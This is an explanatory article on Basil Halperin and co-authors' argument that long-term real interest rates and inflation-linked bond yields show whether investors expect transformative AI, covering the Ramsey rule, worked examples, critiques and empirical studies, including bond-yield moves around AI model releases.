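# Basil Halperin on what real interest rates imply about AGI timelines

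## Who Basil Halperin is and what he claims about interest rates and AI

Basil Halperin is a macroeconomist at the University of Virginia who works on monetary policy, economic growth and artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2023 he has argued, together with Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish, that long-term interest rates provide evidence about when AI will transform the economy. They argue that if investors expected that transformation soon, rates would be much higher than they are, whether investors thought AI would make humanity rich or wipe it out. Most other forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks, come from surveys of AI researchers or from models of computing power. Halperin instead uses the behavior of investors, who have money at stake.

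### Career and the origin of the argument

Halperin studied mathematics and economics at the University of Chicago, according to his University of Virginia profile. In *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a September 2025 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, he recalled that his first job after college was at a quantitative hedge fund, where he researched and traded inflation-linked bonds. He later tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the same kind of bonds. He also worked as a data scientist at Uber and finished a PhD at MIT in 2024. He then did a one-year postdoc at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and moved to the University of Virginia in 2025.

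Halperin's academic work started with central banks. He and Daniele Caratelli studied what a central bank should do when changing prices costs firms money, and they concluded that it should let inflation fall when productivity rises instead of holding inflation steady. In the summer of 2020 he tried GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and he says he freaked out a little. By 2025 he was spending at least half his working time on the economics of AI. He co-wrote *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and has helped run the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship, which he discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors.

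Halperin's interest-rate argument came out of debates with friends in San Francisco who thought transformative AI was close. He credits one of them in particular, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness. When Halperin began thinking about the question, in 2020 and 2021, long-term real interest rates in the US and the UK were below zero, so investors were accepting a small loss of purchasing power to store wealth for thirty years. People who expect to be either very rich or dead within a decade do not usually accept a loss on their savings.

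### Real rates, consumption smoothing and efficient markets

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after subtracting expected inflation. A $100 loan at 5% pays back $105 after a year. If prices rise by 3% that year, the $105 buys about 2% more than the $100 did, so the real rate is about 2%. The 5% is the nominal rate, the one newspapers usually print.

Nobody knows what inflation will be over a thirty-year loan, so economists who start from nominal rates have to estimate what lenders expected, and they often do it badly. Inflation-linked bonds avoid much of this problem. These are government bonds whose payments rise with inflation (called TIPS in the US), so an investor who buys one at a yield of 2% and holds it to the end earns roughly 2% a year on top of inflation, however high inflation turns out to be. The yield is therefore close to a directly observed real rate, though it also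 reflects how easily the bond trades and how much compensation investors want for risk. Halperin and his co-authors also had only a short record to work with, starting in 1985 for the UK and 1999 for the US.

Consumption smoothing is people's preference for spreading consumption evenly over time. It follows from falling marginal utility, which means that one more unit of consumption is worth less to a person as they get richer. An extra $900 a month matters far more to somebody who has $100 than to somebody who has a million. So a person who expects a large raise next year has less reason to save this year, because the money would be worth less to them after the raise. A person who expects to die next year has no reason to save except to provide for heirs, and human extinction would leave no heirs.

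The last piece is the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that market prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Greed keeps prices in line. If you knew that General Motors was about to have a very profitable year and its share price did not reflect this, you would buy the shares, and your buying would push the price up.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. In *AGI and the EMH*, the post that started the discussion, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) concede that any given price is "almost certainly wrong", but argue that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that a price reflects the beliefs of the marginal trader, the person right on the edge between buying and selling, who he thinks is likely to be better informed than average. Plenty of bond traders may never have thought about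 AGI, but prices can still reflect it if people who have thought about it control enough money to move them.

To support the idea that markets have foresight, the authors tell a story about Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence think tank RAND in the 1950s. After the US announced its hydrogen bomb tests, Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had risen 461% while those of comparable met
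producers had stayed flat. He wrote a paper that correctly named lithium as the bomb's ingredient, and his superiors suppressed it. Halperin likes the story but warns against reading much into such anecdotes. He is right to, because one good guess about a metal does not show that investors can forecast thirty years ahead.

### The argument in three steps

Investors would have less reason to save if they became convinced that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Transformative AI means AI with an impact at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. If investors expected it to go well, they would expect to be far richer later and to need their savings less. If they expected it to kill everyone, they would not expect to be alive to spend their savings.

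When people save less, real interest rates rise. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March that year, Halperin compared savings to apples, which cost more when fewer reach the market. Greater demand for capital from companies also raises rates, and he thinks borrowing to build data centres is probably already doing so. Economists quantify the savings side with the Ramsey rule, which links the real rate to impatience, the risk of death and expected consumption growth.

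The remaining step is the observation that long-term real rates are not unusually high. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had passed 5%.

Most people who want to know what investors think of AI look at Nvidia's share price. Halperin uses interest rates instead, mainly because the two scenarios push share prices in opposite directions. Rapid growth might raise company profits, while extinction makes every share worthless, so an unremarkable stock market could reflect either indifference to AI or a mixture of great hope and great fear. Even the effect of rapid growth is unclear, because a share is worth its future profits discounted by the interest rate, and its price falls if rates rise faster than profits. Interest rates rise in both scenarios, so a rise would not show which one investors expected.

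### How extreme the two scenarios are

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a November 2023 draft paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, defines two kinds of transformative AI. Aligned transformative AI is technology that causes global GDP to grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned AI is technology that causes human extinction.

The authors took the 30% from Tom Davidson, a researcher who had used it to define "explosive growth", and they call it a rough approximation. The reasoning behind it is that growth went up about tenfold with the industrial revolution and might do so again. Halperin's own points of comparison give a sense of the scale:

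| Growth per year | Where it occurs | Years for output to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Before the industrial revolution | 231 | 1.03 times as large |
| 3% | Recent growth | 23 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | China, for about three decades after its market reforms | 7 | 2.6 times |
| 30% | Aligned transformative AI | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

China's boom is the most remarkable period of sustained growth that Halperin cites, and the definition requires the whole world to grow at three times that rate. He compares such growth to an entire economy improving almost as fast as computer chips have.

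The claim therefore leaves out many possible kinds of AI. AGI could arrive, do most office work and raise growth to only 5% a year because construction, regulation or something else held it back. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that 5% growth would be astounding, given that the US only reached about 4% in the late 1990s, but that it would still be hard to detect from interest rates. Chow and colleagues consider defining aligned AI by its abilities instead, as technology that can perform every cognitive task humans perform. They set this definition aside because such technology would plausibly bring explosive growth anyway. Many economists would dispute that prediction, and for anyone who does, low real rates are not evidence against AGI itself.

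The definition of unaligned AI also has a gap, because it excludes an AI takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. If the machines ran the economy at 40% growth, that takeover would, on a literal reading, count as aligned AI. The reasoning about saving does not apply to that case, because it depends on people expecting either to consume much more or to die.

### What the authors concluded in 2023

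The three steps show, at most, that investors are not betting on either scenario. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues offered two interpretations. Investors may be right, and transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years. Or they may be badly wrong, in which case real rates are much too low, and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

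Bond market data alone can't settle which of these is true. For that the authors rely on the EMH, which they treat as a reasonable starting assumption without trying to defend it fully. When they considered whether readers should revise their own AI timelines (their beliefs about when AGI or transformative AI will arrive), they answered "Probably!" They were more confident about shorter horizons. They wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years, but only that investors did not seem to put particularly high odds on arrival in the next 30 to 50 years.

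They described the argument as the best existing "outside view" evidence on AI timelines, though they also told readers to treat it as only one model among several. An inside view builds a detailed model of how the technology will develop, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra did in 2020 when she estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. An outside view instead relies on something with a general track record, here the ability of markets to pool information. Good outside views are scarce for an event with so few precedents, so calling this one the best is a more modest claim than it sounds.

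### From forum post to working paper

The text first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently. Its authors acknowledged that they had run no formal statistical tests, explaining that it was a blog post and not a journal article.

Two months later Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, opened a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. The post, listed first in the announcement, was one of six winners that shared $225,000. Because the contest sought challenges to the funder's own views, the award is better evidence that the argument was new and interesting than that the judges believed it.

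The November 2023 draft reads like an economics paper. Besides the two definitions, it has regressions, forecasts by professional forecasters from 89 countries, and a discussion of stocks, land and commodities. The advice on how to bet against government bonds no longer has its own section. The conclusion is now the milder claim that monitoring real rates is "a promising framework" for forecasting AI timelines.

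By December 2024 the paper was 43 pages long, and the authors had narrowed its title, which had ended in "asset pricing", to *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) date the newest version to June 2026 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond yields that they last revised in July 2026. The core argument is still that growth and extinction risk both raise real rates. The paper also allows that people who become less certain about their future may save more as a precaution, which would lower rates.

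Halperin may have retreated slightly from a causal claim. The December 2024 abstract states that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term real rates, while Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 finding as a positive correlation between growth and medium-term rates. That could be their paraphrase, but Halperin made the same correction himself in March 2026, when he said that higher growth leads to higher interest rates and then added "or correlationally leads to".

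### Where Halperin stands now

In September 2025 Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he was "substantially more bullish" on transformative AI than markets were, and he cited his change of research field as proof. He uses the interest-rate argument mainly as a reason to worry less about very short timelines, such as those in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives within a couple of years. He thinks markets are better at pricing things that pay off soon, so the lack of any sign of AGI in market prices is stronger evidence about the next few years than about the 2050s.

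He made a similar argument to the Mercatus Center in March 2026. The US 30-year real rate had by then reached 2.75%, which he acknowledged was the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still considered it within historical norms and far below what investors would demand if they believed what people in San Francisco believe. He reads bond prices as ruling out the extreme scenario on a short horizon. He found something like the late 1990s entirely plausible, with AI companies making a great deal of money and growth surging but staying far short of 30%. In the long run, he thinks growth could accelerate rapidly if machines come close to replacing human labour altogether, and he cites growth models and past economic accelerations.

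He applied his reading of the market to the next five years, the next ten, and "maybe even the next 20". In January 2023, he and his co-authors had written of 30 to 50 years.

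## Economic theory: why expected growth or extinction should raise real rates

Take someone deciding whether to spend $100 today or lend it for a year. If she lends it she gets back more than $100, but each dollar will be worth less to her by then, because she is impatient, because she might be dead, and because she expects to be richer. She lends more if the interest more than makes up for this, and less if it doesn't. Once everybody has adjusted in this way, the real interest rate equals the rate at which a dollar loses its value to the people who save. This is the Ramsey rule:

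r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience plus the yearly risk of death, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The last symbol, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning how readily people shift consumption between dates when interest rates change. A 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about 1/σ percent, so people with a low σ want a lot of interest before they will save for a richer future. (The January 2023 post used σ for the inverse of this quantity, so it multiplied where the later paper divides.)

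For a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%, about six times the highest rate in their data.

Extinction risk raises the real rate through ρ. In the simplest version of the model, a single household represents everyone, so its risk of death is humanity's risk of extinction. If that risk is a steady 2% a year, there is a 2% chance that nobody will be alive to use a dollar lent for a year. This adds about two percentage points to the real rate, regardless of σ.

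### When investors are unsure

The calculation above assumes that investors know what growth will be. If they don't, the interest rate depends on the average value of a future dollar across all the futures they consider possible, and this average can be very different from the dollar's value at average growth.

Suppose investors have log utility (σ = 1, so doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar) and discount for impatience at a rate ρ of 1%, with continuous compounding. They see a 20% chance of 30% growth for the next ten years and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The ten-year real yield should then be about 5.1%, rather than the 8.6% implied by average growth of 7.6%. Before discounting for impatience, an extra dollar in ten years is worth 5% as much as one today in the boom and 82% as much in the ordinary future, or 66% on average. That is a decline of 4.1% a year,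 and adding ρ gives 5.1%.

Replacing the boom with a 20% chance of extinction within ten years gives a yield of about 5.2%. The future dollar is worth nothing after extinction, compared with 5% in the boom, so the two scenarios look very similar in the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi note that a bond's payment is worthless to investors after extinction, and might also be worthless in a post-scarcity economy where everybody can consume whatever they like.

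A probability p of extinction or a growth boom within the life of a T-year bond adds roughly −ln(1−p)/T to the bond's yield. This formula is exact for extinction and slightly too high for a boom. A 20% chance adds about 2.2 percentage points to a ten-year yield but only 0.7 to a thirty-year yield, because the longer bond spreads the same loss of value over three times as many years. A 50% chance adds 6.9 points over ten years and 2.3 over thirty. Modest probabilities are therefore hard to detect in thirty-year yields.

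The rule also makes the economists' long dispute about σ less important than it first appears:

| σ | Real rate, 2% growth for certain | Real rate, 30% growth for certain | Points added to the ten-year yield by a 20% chance of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 31% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 1.6 |

The value of σ would matter a great deal if a boom were certain, but when a boom is only possible, its effect on real rates depends mostly on its probability, because a dollar in the boom is worth little under any of these values of σ.

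### What Ajeya Cotra's timelines would imply

In their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish ran this kind of calculation on real forecasts. They started from Ajeya Cotra's 2022 update, which gave 2040 as the median date for transformative AI, and smoothed her forecast into a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising to 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed that the technology, if it arrived, would have a 15% chance of killing everyone, a figure borrowed from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund, and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. Without the technology, growth would stay at 1.8%.

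Their model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, and a thirty-year rate of 5.9% with Cotra's timelines. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer, since her yearly odds add up to about 63% over thirty years, which implies an extra 3.3 points.

The authors then varied the inputs. Moving the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% only raised the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. Timelines mattered far more:

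| Belief about transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

They also tried adding a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing altogether by 2053. Cotra's timelines still added 2.1 points.

The actual thirty-year rate was 1.6%, so the model's estimate was 1.2 points too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the error to the model's simplicity, since it omits factors such as precautionary saving. They ask readers to look at the three-point difference instead of the level. That seems fair for Cotra's timelines and anything shorter. But the 1.2-point error is as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance by 2043, so the calculation can't be used to tell whether investors held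 that belief or none.

### Why the authors prefer bonds to shares

Shares would be worthless after extinction, and faster growth could move their prices either way. The Ramsey rule shows that the direction depends on σ. If a company's dividends grow at rate g forever, its shares are worth this year's dividend divided by r − g. With σ at 0.5 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% lifts the interest rate from 5% to 7%. The gap between the two widens from 3% to 4%, and the share price falls by a quarter. With σ at exactly 1 the price doesn't move, and above 1 it rises. (The authors print this condition the wrong way round, both in the 2023 draft and in an appendix to the post, though the draft's own example, with σ at 0.1, is correct.)

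In the appendix, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also give more practical reasons. A government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give them away, as OpenAI had done by capping its investors' returns. The company might also be private and so not included in any share index.

One commenter replied that investors should look at semiconductor shares relative to other shares. A higher discount rate lowers all share prices, so comparing chipmakers with other companies removes much of its effect, and the big chipmakers are publicly traded. However, this comparison still can't detect fear of extinction.

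Investors may be buying AI shares as insurance, so high prices for those shares don't necessarily show that they expect a boom they will enjoy. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy AI shares because the shares would pay off if AI displaced them. The shares command a premium in his model because ordinary investors can't buy into private AI companies. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface.

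### When growth fails to raise rates

The Ramsey rule depends on growth making a future dollar less valuable. Halperin, his coauthors and several critics have found cases where growth might not have this effect.

Growth could become more uncertain as well as faster. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, the rule gains an extra term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. With σ at 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a point, and a standard deviation of 20 points lowers it by two points. The variance term reflects precautionary saving, because an extra dollar is worth most in the futures where people are poor.

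This can cancel the effect of a large boom on rates. The earlier illustration assumed growth of at least 2%. Suppose instead that investors see a 20% chance of 30% growth, a 60% chance of 2%, and a 20% chance that their consumption shrinks by 5% a year for a decade. Average growth is 6.2%, but the ten-year yield is about 2.9%, slightly lower than with no AI at all. In a 2026 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI will bring long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, whereas the plain rule would add about five points if growth rose from 2% to 7%.

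By the same reasoning, the prospect of a catastrophe that leaves people alive but poor lowers rates, because it makes safe savings more valuable. Only the prospect of extinction reliably raises them, because nobody would be left to spend the savings.

Another exception arises if people care about how much they consume relative to others. In the extreme case, utility depends only on the difference between a person's consumption and the average, so a boom that lifted everyone's consumption equally wouldn't change the value people get from an extra dollar, and rates wouldn't move. Chow and colleagues accept this but answer that growth still raises rates as long as people care at all about their absolute consumption. It seems unlikely that people care only about relative consumption, but caring about it even partly would weaken the effect.

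New goods are a more serious problem. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that if new products keep appearing, marginal utility can stay high forever even as consumption grows without limit. For example, people who expected to be able to buy a treatment in 2045 that added fifty years of healthy life would have a strong reason to save, however rich they expected to be.

In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a critique published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Decker (2025) goes further and argues that AGI might lower rates. His example is television, which became cheaper and much better. If AI improves goods while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment later, and people should save more now.

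Decker's television example is weaker than Trammell's argument. Better goods make each dollar go further, but they also make people better off, which reduces their need for an extra dollar. If everything became several times better at the same price, the two effects would cancel at σ = 1, and Decker's result would require σ above 1. Official statisticians also try to count better quality as a fall in prices. To the extent they succeed, an inflation-linked bond pays out fewer dollars when goods improve, which makes it a worse way to save for those goods.

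That reply doesn't work for entirely new goods. The authors concede that under Trammell's assumptions, the prospect of aligned AI would leave rates unchanged. The best remaining answer is that past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics and air travel. If faster growth has nevertheless gone with higher rates, new goods have not usually been enough to cancel the effect, though AI might be different.

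People might also fail to think ahead. Halperin and his coauthors reply that if consumers are short-sighted but investors in financial markets are not, bond prices will still reflect expected growth or extinction.

### Would people who expected doom spend more?

If nobody in the markets thought ahead, bond prices would reflect neither an approaching extinction nor an approaching boom. The other exceptions apply only to growth, but one critic objects to the extinction argument on the grounds that few people who expected the world to end would borrow heavily to enjoy themselves. The critic reasons that if the world ends, nothing they did will have mattered, so they may as well plan for the case where it doesn't.

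Expected extinction should raise real rates because people can enjoy what they spend now whether or not the world survives, but their savings only help them if it does. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow at 0%. If she borrows $10, she expects to repay $5 on average. She would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%.

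The argument also doesn't require people to throw parties. With log utility, no interest and even odds of surviving some future danger, the best plan is to spend twice as much each year before the danger as after it. For most people that would mean saving less, which is enough to raise rates. But if the periods before and after the danger are equally long, the better plan is worth only about as much as 6% more consumption throughout, and many households wouldn't bother to work it out. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect a slow or partial response than to expect none.

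### Who gets the gains

The argument so far depends on growth making bond buyers richer. If AI instead enriches its owners and puts everyone else out of work, most people would have good reason to save as much as they can.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They argued that asset prices reflect something like a wealth-weighted average of investors, so if a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend now would dominate. They also thought growth above 30% would be impossible unless the whole economy benefited.

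The first reply is weaker than it looks. The 2023 draft surveys models in which people can't insure themselves against personal misfortune. In these models, interest rates depend on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. In the simplest one, personal risk lowers interest rates, but faster growth still raises them by as much as it would without that risk. That result requires personal risk to be unrelated to how the economy as a whole is doing, and the worry with AI is that the boom itself would take away people's wages.

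Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled unequal gains twice and reached opposite conclusions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing to accumulate capital before transformative AI arrives. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human labour. The total amount of labour stays fixed, and each household's share of it depends on how much capital the household owns at that moment. In the main case the share is proportional, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

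Households therefore save frantically before the arrival date. Since they all do so, nobody gets ahead, and everyone has given up consumption for nothing. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma. He took beliefs about the arrival date from Cotra and from the forecasting platform Metaculus:

| Source of timelines | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
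|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

More saving leads to higher interest rates in the model because owning capital earns a household a share of AI labour, while holding bonds does not. If borrowing cost no more than capital earned, every household would borrow without limit to buy capital and the AI labour that comes with it, so the interest rate has to rise until they stop. This result depends on the assumption that bonds earn no share of AI labour. If they did, interest rates would match the return on capital, which falls as savings accumulate. The model also has households saving about 80% of output at the start, which Maresca admits is extreme.

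In 2026 Halperin published a model in which rates fall. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate drops to near zero. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the Ramsey rule would give a risk-free rate of 12% at that level of growth. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

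Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few such assets, and their wages may lose value. Their consumption can then fall while total consumption rises, so they will accept a very low return on safe assets.

Two changes between the 2025 and 2026 models reverse the predicted effect on interest rates. First, households in the 2025 model start out identical and end up with equal shares of AI labour, so they all enjoy the 30% growth. The usual upward pressure on rates therefore applies in full, and the race adds to it. In the 2026 model households differ, and those who determine bond yields can miss the boom. Second, bonds serve a different purpose. In the race they earn no claim on AI, so they must pay more to attract buyers. In the later model, people threatened by AI hold bonds for safety,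 even when the bonds pay almost nothing.

The 2026 assumptions seem more realistic, since households don't all own the same amount of capital. How far they apply depends on who buys government bonds. An investor with many AI shares as well as bonds expects to gain from the boom, and would want to sell her bonds unless they paid more. Maresca's result holds only if investors like her have little influence on bond yields. His boom is also much smaller than the 30% growth in Halperin's definition. Halperin and his coauthors claim that such growth must benefit everyone, but that claim is as much about politics as economics.

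Even if rich investors do set the price, they may not behave as the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi describe a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and because these households save a larger share of what they have, their extra savings push interest rates down. The disagreement is partly about timing. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years has a reason to spend now, but someone whose shares have already tripled may have more money than she wants to spend.

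Inequality doesn't weaken the extinction half of the argument, because extinction would leave no winners. But if hopes of an unequal boom lower interest rates while fears of extinction raise them, unremarkable rates could reflect a mixture of both. Halperin and his co-authors gave this kind of ambiguity as their main reason for not using share prices.

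## Statistical studies of growth, mortality, AI news and bond yields

In theory, faster growth can raise real rates, lower them or leave them unchanged, so the historical record matters. Chow and colleagues first compared the yield on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Their line of best fit, applied to the end of 2022, predicts average growth over the next decade of 2.6% in the US, where the ten-year real yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% in the UK, where it was −0.2%. They add that making such predictions takes the line "far too seriously".

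The data are more limited than they seem. The American yields start in 1999, so by 2022 only four year-ends were followed by twenty years of growth data, and those four periods share seventeen of their twenty years. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together. The authors acknowledge the overlap and present the result only as a correlation.

### Growth forecasts and real rates

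Forecasts allow a better test because the theory is about expected growth. Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters in 89 countries what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared the growth forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. They measured real rates using inflation-linked bond yields for some countries, and by subtracting forecast inflation from nominal yields for a wider group. They also subtracted an allowance for government default risk, based on the price of credit default swaps, which insure against default.

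Their November 2023 draft gives these estimates of how many points the real rate moved for each point of expected growth:

| What they compared | Inflation-linked yields, consumption growth | Inflation-linked yields, GDP growth | Nominal yields less forecast inflation, consumption growth | Nominal yields less forecast inflation, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
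| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The authors trust the estimates based on changes in real rates more than those based on levels, because they can't measure the level of a country's real rate very precisely. All twelve estimates based on changes are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. They average 0.53. In the Ramsey rule this number is 1/σ, so σ would be about 1.9, and rates would be about twice as sensitive to growth as in the authors' illustration, where σ is 1.

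At the estimated coefficient of 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates, but the estimate comes from far smaller movements. To reduce noise, the authors dropped every observation in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, though they say the estimates stay positive with those observations included. A jump of 28 points is 56 times the largest change they kept. Ordinary upgrades to a growth forecast also don't come with a serious prospect of machines replacing most workers, so they are a poor guide to how worried savers would behave. The estimate could also be too low, because a single country that expects a boom can hold its interest rates down by borrowing from abroad, which the world as a whole can't do.

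Halperin doesn't put much weight on the exact number either. He told the podcast Justified Posteriors that macroeconomics "does not have an amazing track record" of precise predictions, and that he relies on the direction of the effect.

Expected growth also explains very little of the variation in interest rates, never more than 10% in the regressions on changes and usually less than 5%. Chow and colleagues reply that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh population ageing and everything else that moves rates. That is convincing if investors are nearly sure of a boom, but a 20% chance of one would add only about two percentage points to ten-year yields, and other forces could easily hide that.

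These regressions also can't establish the abstract's claim that higher growth expectations cause higher rates. A surge in government spending, for example, could raise both. The authors planned to address this with patents. An unexpectedly valuable patent gives investors a reason, largely unrelated to the bond market, to expect more growth, so a rise in real rates after such patents would be much better evidence of cause and effect. The section on this test in the 2023 draft ends with "In progress". Andrews and Farboodi mention no patent test in their summary of the June 2026 version.

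### Why earlier studies found weaker links

Several earlier studies found little relationship between growth and real rates, or a negative one. Chow and colleagues blame the way economists measured real rates. Most inferred expected inflation from past inflation, which is inaccurate when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% over the next year. Assuming that inflation would stay at 3.7% would have put the real rate one percentage point too low.

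Default risk distorts the longer histories of real interest rates. The economist Paul Schmelzing's estimates jump during the Napoleonic wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this is because lenders worried they wouldn't be repaid.

The length of the loan also matters. A central bank that raises short-term rates can slow the economy for a year or two because prices and wages take time to adjust, so high real rates coincide with low growth. Over ten years or more, this effect should fade and expected growth should have more influence on rates. A study of short-term rates can therefore find a negative link between real rates and growth even if the theory is right about long-term rates.

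These are good reasons to prefer the newer data, but they cover only a few decades. During that time populations aged and grew more slowly, which may have lowered both economic growth and interest rates. The older studies cover a much longer period with worse measurements, and neither set of data includes anything like an AI boom.

### Do people save less when they expect to die?

Because human extinction can't be studied with a regression, the closest evidence comes from studies of individuals who learn that they will live longer or shorter lives than they thought. Chow and colleagues collected several of these studies.

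Two of the studies come from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler compared places and periods with and without a new AIDS treatment, and found that people saved more and spent more on education once the treatment had increased their life expectancy. Ciancio and colleagues ran an experiment with people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. After the researchers corrected their beliefs, the participants invested more in farming and livestock.

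Emily Oster and two colleagues studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney studied Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and found that each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

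These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But several of them measure decisions about schooling or livestock, which don't directly affect the bond market. Expecting extinction could reduce saving more than expecting one's own death, because extinction leaves no heirs to save for. It could also reduce saving less, because people can dismiss a forecast about AI much more easily than the result of a genetic test.

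The Cold War offers something closer to a shared danger, but the 2023 draft seems to contain an error about it. The draft says that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, citing a 1990 survey of 431 people analysed by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod. That would count against the theory, yet the draft presents it as support. Russett and Slemrod titled their 1993 article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, so they found that less fear went with more saving. The draft also says that the US saving rate rose along with public fear of war, which may be the same mistake. Its one result in the expected direction is a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, where more fear went with less saving.

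Even with the direction settled, this is weak evidence about AI. Most people expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, and anyone who expected to survive but be poor had a reason to save more.

Stock prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis show more directly how investors treat such dangers. A study that Chow and colleagues cite found that companies with headquarters more exposed to the missiles lost more of their value. Richard Burdekin and Pierre Siklos concluded from share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. Investors may have judged that risk correctly, or they may have seen no point in preparing for it.

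### How bond yields move when companies release AI models

If investors care about transformative AI, bond yields should move when investors learn something important about it. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with more than half in 2025.

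They found that Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for at least six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before the release, which is plausible because outside testers often had early access.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things moved bond yields in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests designed for small samples. In one, they replaced the real dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields moved as much around the random dates. In the other, they kept the dates but shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values, which are the chances of seeing such a large movement if releases had no effect. They are corrected for the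 number of different bonds examined.

| Test | All releases, 15 trading days either side | All releases, 30 trading days either side | "Faster" releases, 15 days | "Faster" releases, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.030 | 0.120 |

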